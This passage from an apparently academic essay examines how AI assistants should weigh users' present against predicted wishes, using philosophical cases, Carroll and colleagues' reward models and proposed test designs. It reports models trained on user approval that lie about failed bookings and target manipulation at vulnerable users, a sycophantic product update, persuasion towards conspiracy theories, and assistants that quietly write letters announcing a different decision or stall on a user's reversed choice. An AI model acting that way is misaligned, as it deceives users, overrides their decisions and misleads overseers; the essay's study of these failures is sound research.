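Two more of Pettigrew's examples show why later approval is a poor guide on its own. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. She would love whichever child she had, so if she conceived now she would later be glad she had not waited. An assistant that aimed only at her later approval would therefore have no reason to advise her to wait. But her approval would come from her bond with the child and wouldn't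 show that she had chosen well.

Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book would disappoint her and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, her assistant couldn't identify a choice she will be happy with, because she would regret either. A tester should ask the model for a forecast under each option whenever the choice could change what the user values.

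### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else.

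Suppose he does ask in middle age. His wife may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise. She seems to have obligations to two different people.

The wife's position is much like that of the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example, which Alice asked to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food before later ordering some. Serving the present wish is an odd rule for both of them. Under that rule, the wife should make the promise when her husband is young and break it when he is middle-aged. If she serves the wish she predicts, she should never promise at all. She keeps her word only if she treats his earlier wish as binding after it has changed.

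There are good reasons to do so in the nobleman's case that don't apply to most users. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, which few people would say of a diet or a gym class. The peasants will also lose the land if his wife gives in, so more is at stake than his own good. Like him, though, Alice asked to be bound. An assistant that refuses her fast food is following her own instruction, whereas one that refuses Ruth's pass is acting only on its guess.

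### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew himself proposes a compromise, that a person should choose by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. The table applies this to Ruth's pass with invented ratings out of 10. Last autumn she was saving for a holiday, in January she is keen on the gym, and by summer she has lost interest.

| | Weight | Year's pass | Monthly pass |
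|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth last autumn | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ruth in January | 0.6 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruth in the summer | 0.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The annual pass scores slightly higher. If January's weight falls to 0.5 and the summer's rises to 0.4, the monthly pass scores higher, at 5.5 to 5.1.

The table assumes that Ruth will certainly lose interest. If there is a 20% chance that her January ratings will last, her expected summer ratings become 3.2 for the year's pass and 5.8 for the monthly one. The year's pass then scores higher, 5.6 to 5.4, even with the second set of weights. The method therefore gives the forecast a definite role alongside present wishes, whereas serving only present wishes puts all the weight on January and serving only predicted wishes puts it all on the summer.

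Better forecasts can't determine how much weight each wish should get. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set these weights, and one example there suggests that past wishes often deserve little. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and is now committed to physics. If friends invite her to join a band on the day she gets a university place, it is hard to see why she should give up physics for her old ambition. The nobleman, however, asks his wife to uphold his earlier wish.

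The ratings also have to mean the same thing at different times. If Ruth simply gives lower numbers in the summer, the average will be misleading. Villiger raised the same problem about comparing the values of different people. In the example, a small change in the weights changes the outcome, so an assistant that sets them without telling her has in effect made the choice for her.

### Reasoning with the user

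In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) asks whether a personal AI adviser should hold to the values a user started with or follow those values as they change, and calls this the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of who the user is now and another of who they would like to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap.

Suppose the user wants to be a vegetarian and asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser mentions vegetarianism, and the user says that this isn't something they care about. There are three possible explanations:

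- The adviser misunderstood the user from the start.
- The user has really changed.
- The user still holds the ideal but is making an excuse or doesn't realise it.

"I never wanted that" suggests that the person's earlier statement misreported their wishes, and "I no longer want that" suggests that their wishes have changed, but someone making an excuse could say either. An adviser will encourage lapses if it always accepts the new statement and miss real changes if it never does.

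Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together, with the adviser able to question the user's decisions but not veto them. The adviser asks what the user used to believe, how they felt when it gave its advice, and what has changed, and the user can ask for the adviser's reasons. By default, the adviser supports the values the user has thought through and endorsed. It expects a fuller explanation for an abrupt, major change than for a small one with an obvious cause, and it does not change its models if the evidence is unclear.

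The user's feelings also provide some evidence. Guilt suggests that they have lapsed, while a sense of distance from the old ideal suggests that they have changed. Lang acknowledges that guilt can mislead. For example, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he hasn't yet recognised that it is right.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has objected to personalised advisers in general, arguing that someone wondering whether to remain a vegetarian has to make a decision, which a prediction of what they will decide can't replace. Lang replies that this applies only to an adviser that dictates the answer, because one that reasons with the user leaves the decision to them. The reply seems right for advice, but it helps less with an assistant that books classes while the user is asleep, since the assistant has to act on some view of what they want.

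The main objection to reasoning together is that the conversation may change the values it is meant to uncover, which Lang calls the interference problem. People tend to trust machines too much, so if an adviser tells a user that deep down they still want to be a vegetarian, the user may come to believe it. The claim then becomes true because the adviser made it. Lang replies that some influence is unavoidable, that advertisers and friends already influence us, and that an adviser can keep to neutral statements of fact by default.

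These replies show that the problem is familiar, but it may still be large. Lang's method also discourages change. If users have to defend large changes but not the decision to stay the same, some will stay the same to avoid the argument. Many people can't explain why they have stopped liking something, and Ruth shouldn't have to explain why she no longer feels like early classes. The method makes more sense for commitments that people ask for help keeping.

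### The precedent in medicine

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with advance directives, documents in which people say which treatments they want if they lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people her visitor had ever met. He supposes that before she fell ill she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and asks what doctors should do if she then gets another serious illness.

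Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she can no longer judge what would suit her life as a whole. Dworkin therefore defers to the judgement she made when she could.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people sign directives with little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and that patients like Margo can no longer reconsider. She added that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. She argued that doctors should give more weight to the current interests of a patient who, like Margo, is enjoying her life.

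Dresser's first point fits the evidence on forecasting. Healthy people may misjudge life with dementia, much as the transplant patients described earlier misjudged their future happiness. Doctors have less reason to follow a directive based on a poor forecast. But this doesn't fully answer Dworkin, because someone could predict accurately that they would be content with dementia and still not want their life to end that way.

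Dworkin's argument also doesn't support holding Ruth to her January request. It depends on Margo having lost the ability to make the judgement again, but Ruth is as competent to decide in April as she was in January.

When a patient has left no directive, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that compared relatives' predictions with patients' own answers, mostly about hypothetical illnesses. The relatives were right 68% of the time. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed helping relatives with a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on the patient's writing and medical records.

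Villiger objects that such systems still generalise from other people. Critics also worry that a correct prediction isn't a choice. If 80% of people like the patient would refuse a treatment, that is evidence about what the patient would say, but the patient hasn't refused anything. Queloz makes the same objection to AI advisers. The objection is less serious when a patient can't decide at all, because somebody else has to, and an accurate prediction at least helps that person focus on the patient's own values.

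Emails that a patient wrote at forty show what they valued at forty. Unless the designers account for the dates, the predictor may also give those old values authority without anyone having decided that it should. Testing it on healthy volunteers won't reveal this, because even if it correctly predicts what they say they would want after a severe stroke, it has predicted the wishes of healthy people. Researchers would have to follow people into illness and ask them what they want, if they can still answer.

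### What the laboratories tell their models

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that telling an assistant to satisfy a person's preferences doesn't give it a clear aim if those preferences keep changing. The paper suggests that a general assistant should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Ruth's assistant would then need to know what a good assistant does about her pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules that give an answer of sorts, but the companies set these rules themselves, without such an agreement.

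Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a long description of how the company wants its model Claude to behave, which it also uses in training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask the model to consider five things when it helps someone. For Ruth, they might look like this:

| What the model should consider | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | A year's pass |
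| Final goals | Getting fit |
| Unstated standards | Staying within her usual budget |
| Autonomy | Her right to decide about her own life |
| Wellbeing | How the purchase will serve her in the long run |

The constitution contains no formula for weighing present wishes against predicted ones. If the model disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice concerns but should still respect their wishes. It should care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what they "really" want. Askell and Carlsmith consider a user's reliance on the model acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. They also treat asking too many clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault, which limits how much an assistant can discuss a gym booking with the user. Under these rules, the assistant should probably mention the attendance figures once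 and then buy the pass.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to judge what a user wants.

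The Model Spec addresses predicted wishes in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to the passage, a model fails its users if it follows instructions only literally, but risks paternalism if it privately decides what they really want. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond if given relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

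Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example seems to have the same problem, since asking takes a moment and the user may well be grateful. A harder case is a user who hears the forecast, thinks it over and still wants to do something they will probably regret. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's position to be that the model should warn the user and then let them go ahead.

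Both documents therefore leave the final decision to the present user, after an honest warning. They describe what the companies intend, and Askell and Carlsmith state that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. A tester has to check whether the models give the warning and then do as the user asks.

### Where the positions agree

When a user can still decide, there is reason to tell them about the forecast whether one defends present or predicted wishes, because it makes their choice better informed and gives their later self some influence. Lang and both companies also prefer open discussion to acting on a private guess. Hiding the year's pass from Ruth would be hard to defend on any of these views.

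There is also reason to treat reversible and irreversible acts differently. If Ruth can cancel in April for free, buying the pass in January takes nothing from her later self. Fernando's choice is difficult because it binds him, and the case for making a young woman save depends on losses she can't make up at 75. The constitution lists severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude shouldn't cause even when someone asks it to.

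Reversibility can't settle every case, though. Ruth's pass is non-refundable, but she can afford the loss, so the size of the loss matters too. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the gym's discount ends tonight and the assistant holds off past then to be surer of her wishes, she misses the lower price.

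## How serving later wishes can reward changing them

Suppose Ruth's assistant predicts in January that she will prefer the noon class, then waits until April to see whether she does. It will talk to her during those three months, so it could persuade her by mentioning the noon class every few days and calling the 6 a.m. one gruelling. She could also come to prefer the noon class without any persuasion. If the developer rewards the assistant for matching what she wants in April, it earns the same reward either way.

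### Two ways to be right

Anyone with a wrong prediction can change the prediction or change the world to fit it. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, applies this to systems that would predict what incapacitated patients want. In one imagined case, software called Happy Patient predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient prefers surgery, so the doctor shows them gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to protect the software's accuracy score.

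Software can have the same effect without a doctor's help. People who are told that they prefer something become somewhat more likely to prefer it, and they tend to like things more after repeated exposure. In Villiger's example, someone only moderately enjoys a film that Netflix recommended. Netflix could try a different kind of film or keep recommending the same kind until the viewer comes to like it.

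Suppose two assistants each give all their users a 60% chance of wanting the noon class in April.

| | Forecast | Wanted the noon class in April | Would have wanted it without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that predicts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Assistant that persuades | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The two have the same accuracy, calibration and Brier score, because those measures use only the first two columns. The assistants' logs can't supply the last column, since everyone in the logs had an assistant.

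Sharadin accepts that predictions will sometimes influence patients, and objects only when a system influences them in order to make its predictions accurate. Before anyone tries such a system on patients, its developers should have to show that it has no incentive to shape what patients want.

Whether a system has that incentive depends on how developers train and choose it. A model that learns from old records can't have affected the people in them, so its training rewards only prediction. The incentive appears when the model talks to users and then trains on their later answers. It also appears if a company tries several versions and keeps the one with the most satisfied users, even if no version learned from user data.

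Commercial aims make this worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for gradually moving users towards what suits a system's own objectives. If Ruth's assistant earned a commission on noon classes and talked her into wanting them, it could truthfully report that it had booked what she asked for.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

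AI developers usually represent what a person wants as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action, and train a system to collect the highest total. Carroll and colleagues let the function change with the person. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, consists of:

- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, including tastes, beliefs and moods
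- the actions the AI can take
- the probability that each action will change the world or the person in a given way
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. In January, Ruth can therefore score a class she will attend in April, and in April she may score the same class differently.

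In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at 100. Suppose that in his natural state he scores being left alone at 10. The totals, using Bob's feelings at each step, are:

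| Number of steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. No policy is best by both of his reward functions, because in his natural state he wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while as a conspiracy theorist he wants the system always to show it to him.

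One objection is that Bob would score the first step much lower than −100 if he really dreaded this future. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' scores also requires a point to mean the same to both, much as the weighted average for Ruth's pass required her ratings to mean the same in January and in the summer.

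A second example applies the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet no rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. To do that, a rule would also have to depend on how the change came about, or on whether the new wish is a good one to have.

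### Whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person judges the outcome.

| Who judges | Objective | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Real-time reward | Converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| The person at this moment, ignoring the future | Myopic reward | Shows people clickbait |
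| The person at the end | Final reward | Converts Bob even if it plans one step ahead |
| The person at the start | Initial reward | Keeps a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Privileged reward | Depends on the designer choosing well |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Natural shifts reward | Can push someone into a life they will hate |
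| The person at each moment, if their wishes develop as they would have without the AI | Constrained real-time reward | Often permits only inaction |
| Every version the person could become | ParetoUD | Leaves Diana on the couch |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. The converted Bob judges everything that happened, including the conversion, so his original objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by persuading them.

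Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from giving Bob new wishes that are easier to satisfy, so this reward seems safer. But if he is a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one and bring him back if he starts to lose interest. The same could happen with a therapy chatbot that learned to give the replies a user first approved of. If the user approved of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would encourage them when he might otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him again later may not help, since he may still approve.

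Initial reward can also change a person's wishes, as in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then hate it. Privileged reward leads to the same mistake if the designer decides that Derek's ambition is the correct wish to serve.

The natural shifts reward allows people's wishes to develop, but scores each step by the wishes they would have had by then if left alone. Derek would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective prevents this by forbidding any change in how his wishes develop. But it also forbids changes most people would welcome, such as a music teacher giving a pupil a love of opera.

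ParetoUD requires that every version of the person consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing, and that no permitted alternative be better for one version without being worse for another. In Diana's case, her tired self considers every nudge worse than doing nothing, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a person's possible selves disagree this much, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

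These toy examples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Other objectives are possible, such as one that allows some influence but penalises large changes. The results are therefore stronger evidence that none of the eight is safe to use everywhere than that no good objective exists.

### Why a different horizon doesn't solve it

A designer might try to prevent influence by having the system plan only a short way ahead. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. Converting him costs 110 points at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 at each later one (100 instead of 10). Over a horizon of *H* steps, it pays off if

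90 × (*H* − 1) > 110,

which requires at least three steps. A short horizon also rules out slow persuasion that takes many conversations.

Over a long horizon, even a small gain per step is enough to favour converting Bob. If converting him gained only 1 point at each later step, it would yield a higher total reward after 112 steps, or less than four months of daily conversations. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where an AI can permanently change a person from one version into another. If the best long-run average reward is even slightly higher after the change than without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will favour the change.

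But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the service less, and a system with a short horizon ignores that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others, and a designer may not know in advance which will matter more.

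### Evidence from ratings and feedback

Recommender systems provided early evidence that predictions can influence the answers used to check them. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues found that when a system displayed a predicted rating, users tended to move their own ratings towards it, whether or not it was accurate. Although this doesn't show that they enjoyed the films any more or less, it does mean that a tester shouldn't show a forecast to the people whose later ratings will be used to check it.

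Language models can learn to influence users when developers train them on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user then gives up on the trip, they no longer want the booking that the model can't make.

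The model also learned to target its manipulation. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it recognised them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The simulated users may be more easily led than real ones, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is.

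A milder case occurred in a real product the following year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April update to GPT-4o made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI believes this contributed to the problem along with other changes. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but the company began withdrawing it within days of release. Nobody reported whether users' wishes changed, but the case shows that training on users' approval can reward a model for behaviour its developer doesn't want.

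*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes what amounts to a human version of Bob's case. In one experiment, 814 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised people's belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, with better arguments. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the model for promoting conspiracy theories.

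The experiment measured beliefs rather than wishes, and the model was following instructions to persuade. The effect was also fairly easy to reduce. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Talking to a future self

An assistant could also present its forecast as a simulated person. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 name a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes to an AI version of themselves, 30 years older, with their aged face and a copy of their voice. It spoke as if it had taken one of the options. A control group thought the decision over on their own.

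| Future selves the person met | Outcome | Share of people | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, who chose the first option | Switched to the first option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One, who chose the second option | Switched to the second option | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Two, one for each option | Switched to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Three, including one with a new option | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

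According to the paper's abstract, meeting a single future self significantly moved people towards its option, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values are 0.068 and 0.054, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first result compares 7 of 38 people with 3 of 37, and a two-sided Fisher test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.31, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

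The results for two and three future selves are stronger. About a third of the people who heard from both sides switched their choice. In the group with three future selves, one person in five chose an option that the AI had been the first to suggest. An assistant that "predicted" this choice and then introduced the user to a contented older self who had made it would have helped make the prediction true.

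The designers had the AI describe how each path could turn out well, so these future selves were not forecasts. The new option may also have been a good idea that people were glad to hear. But the study recorded choices immediately after the conversation, and some people may soon have changed back. Those who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through.

The realistic face and voice may not be necessary. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people talked either to a neutral chatbot or to an AI future self that used text, voice or an animated face. All three kinds of future self made people feel more connected to the person they would become, and the three did not differ significantly. People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to feel more connected. Feeling more connected is not the same as wanting different things, but the result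 suggests that an ordinary text assistant could use the same technique.

### Forecasting what would have happened anyway

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both require a counterfactual forecast, a prediction of what the user would come to want if the assistant did not intervene. If that forecast is poor, a system built on either method could attribute to the assistant changes that would have happened anyway, or treat changes the assistant caused as natural.

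A tester can check counterfactual forecasts by giving the assistant to people at random. Suppose a gym offers an assistant to new members and tosses a coin to decide whether each member gets it in January or in May. Everyone answers the same questions about their wishes in January and April. The model uses only the January answers to forecast what each person would want in April without the assistant. The tester scores these forecasts against the April answers of the members still waiting for the assistant, and compares the scores with the usual baselines. The difference between the two groups' April answers shows how far the assistant changed people's wishes on average.

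The trial has to begin before anyone uses the assistant. If the assistant had already talked Ruth into the noon class by March, a model could correctly forecast that she would still want it in June even if the assistant disappeared. But using that forecast would mean treating a wish the assistant had created as her own.

The phrase "without the assistant" is also ambiguous. People on the waiting list may use a rival chatbot, and some will hear about the noon class from friends who have the assistant. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. In their clickbait example, they count showing ordinary news as inaction and call that choice somewhat arbitrary. A tester can instead give everybody the assistant and randomise only whether it mentions the noon class. This would measure the effect of the mention, but not of the assistant as a whole.

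A trial needs many people to detect a small effect. If 30% of people would want the noon class anyway, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Detecting a rise to 32% takes about 8,400 in each. An assistant that manipulated only the most vulnerable 2% of its users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did, could change the overall percentage by at most two points. The tester should therefore decide in advance which users might be most easily influenced, recruit more of them and report their results separately.

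None of the forecasting tests described earlier compared people with and without an assistant. Kirk and colleagues randomised which AI people talked to, but didn't test whether a model could predict the effects. The future-self study has a control group, so a model could forecast what those people would choose after thinking alone. But only four of the 37 switched between their two options, far too few to show whether a model can predict who will switch.

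Simulations avoid this problem, because a tester can rerun the same simulated user's life without the AI. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2022 study that used simulated users of a recommender system to learn how preferences change. A model that fails such a test probably isn't ready for a trial with people. But simulated users respond to influence the way their designers think people do, so a model that passes may only have learned the designers' assumptions.

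Even a well-run trial can't show whether the influence was harmful. If members with the assistant want the noon class more often, they may simply have learned from the assistant that the class exists. Researchers can find out more by telling people what the assistant did and then asking again what they want. After Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and had the AI correct its false claims, average belief in the conspiracy theories fell to slightly below its starting level. If Ruth learns that her assistant mentioned the noon class thirty times because it had predicted she would like it, and she still wants to go, there is better reason to think the assistant helped her discover something she likes.

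## Testing what an assistant does when present and predicted wishes differ

A model can forecast a user's wishes well and still serve the user badly, for example by cancelling classes based on a guess or asking the same question every Monday. To detect this, a tester has to give the assistant a task and record what it does.

Suppose Ruth asked an assistant in January to book her the 6 a.m. class every week. On 1 April the assistant must book her class for 15 April, and it predicts that she will prefer noon by then. It can book 6 a.m., book noon, or ask her. On 15 April the tester finds out which class she wants.

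| What the assistant does | Ruth still wants 6 a.m. | Ruth now wants noon |
|---|---|---|
| Books 6 a.m. | Right class | Outdated booking |
| Books noon | Unwanted change | Right class, but she had no say |
| Asks her | Unnecessary interruption | Useful question |

The tester should report results for the two columns separately, because an assistant that always books 6 a.m. never makes an unwanted change, and one that always asks may never book the wrong class. The tester should also let Ruth answer any question the assistant asks and check the booking that follows. If the assistant books noon without asking, the tester should record whether it told her.

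An assistant can book the wrong class for Ruth because it forecast badly, failed to notice that her wish had already changed, or made a poor decision with a good forecast. To isolate the decision, the tester can supply the forecast. For example, the tester might tell the assistant there is a 40% chance that Ruth will want the noon class, in a set of cases where 40% of users do. Nothing in the records distinguishes the users who changed from those who didn't, so the tester has to judge the assistant by its average result over many users. A second run with the assistant's own forecasts shows how much its forecasting errors worsen that result.

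### When the user rejects the forecast

In some test cases, the user should hear the forecast and reject it. For example, the assistant tells Ruth that most new members stop coming by spring, and she replies that she knows and still wants the year's pass. The assistant could then fail by refusing to buy it, by arguing after she has answered, or by buying a monthly pass without telling her. The tester has to check what the assistant bought, because it may reply politely and still buy the wrong pass.

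*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides evidence of all three failures when a user's instruction contradicts what an assistant has learned about them. Six models spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for an email or announcement to match. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four and usually asked for an explanation first. Without the earlier discussion, the five models that Yang could retest wrote every text. Of the 197 texts that the six models wrote after the discussion, 36% contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

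In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this faithfully, and in 36 the email announced a pause or delay instead. Announcing a different decision was unjustified, even though the founder gave no new reason when asking and a human assistant might also have checked once before writing to a board.

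Yang also tested what people do with such letters. In an imaginary investment, 360 people publicly backed a startup, later decided to withdraw, and told an assistant with scripted replies to write a cancellation letter. These are the results for four of the six scripts:

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
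| First asked if they wanted its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing their earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

People who received the wrong letter gave the assistant no higher ratings for questioning their decision than people who received the right one. Satisfaction ratings could therefore miss the most serious failure.

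Sending a letter is also imperfect evidence of what people wanted. Even when the assistant simply complied, 26 of 60 people said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. Seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 sent a cancellation letter and then said they preferred suspension. A tester should record the instruction, the action and the person's later verdict separately.

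The test also needs cases in which the user asked to be held to an earlier wish, as Alice did with her diet. Yang found a public report from a programmer who wanted to learn and had told an assistant never to supply complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction would have failed this user by supplying the code.

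### Relying on what users have said

Following instructions works less well when the user has misjudged what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. When asked afterwards what had mattered, participants ranked urgency first on average, but across their 750 choices urgency made no overall difference and effort mattered most.

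The researchers then compared rules for predicting the choices:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from what people said | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from what people chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The rule built on people's statements did slightly worse than a rule that ignored them, although it beat the 55.2% from always giving the more common answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the statement-based rule because it gave urgency a third more weight than effort, even though their average ranks were almost the same (2.06 and 2.18). The weights in the last row were also tested on the same choices they came from. A model tested on choices not used to train it scored 60.5%, so the advantage of learning from behaviour is probably real but small. Everyone got the same weights, so the study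 doesn't show how well each person's own statement would have predicted their choices.

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent with no information about a person predicted their new choices correctly 65% of the time. Giving the agent the person's written instructions added six percentage points, and giving it their past choices instead added nine. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%. When people had to pick one of these two informed agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

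Claude Opus 4.5 made different predictions from the instructions and from the past choices for a quarter of the lotteries. When given both, it followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. The overall scores imply that the past choices were right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts, so it relied too much on the instructions. This reduced its accuracy only slightly because neither source was much better than the other. A tester can run the same test on any assistant by giving it a stated wish and a conflicting record of behaviour, and checking which one it follows.

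An accurate stated wish can also do harm when an assistant applies it too widely. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions along with a few remembered facts about the user. In one example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. When the memory also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that left out something critical rose for every model, from a range of 4–16% to a range of 12–64%. Most of those answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

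Length explains most of the effect, since the user asked for short answers and short answers leave things out. But a user who wanted brief recipes in March probably wasn't agreeing to miss a safety warning in November, and one model took only 23 words to tell the user to keep the generator well away from the house.

Cahyono tested two ways to reduce incomplete answers to users whose memory described them as anxious and fond of short answers, and who also asked the model to keep things simple. Telling DeepSeek V4 Pro never to drop critical information, and to admit any omission, cut the share of incomplete answers from 47% to 31%. Having it list the essential points before it saw the user's profile cut the share to 19%.

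The study doesn't show that anyone would come to harm. When another model simulated the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were about equally bad in every condition, perhaps because it already had the information the answers left out. No experts checked which points were critical.

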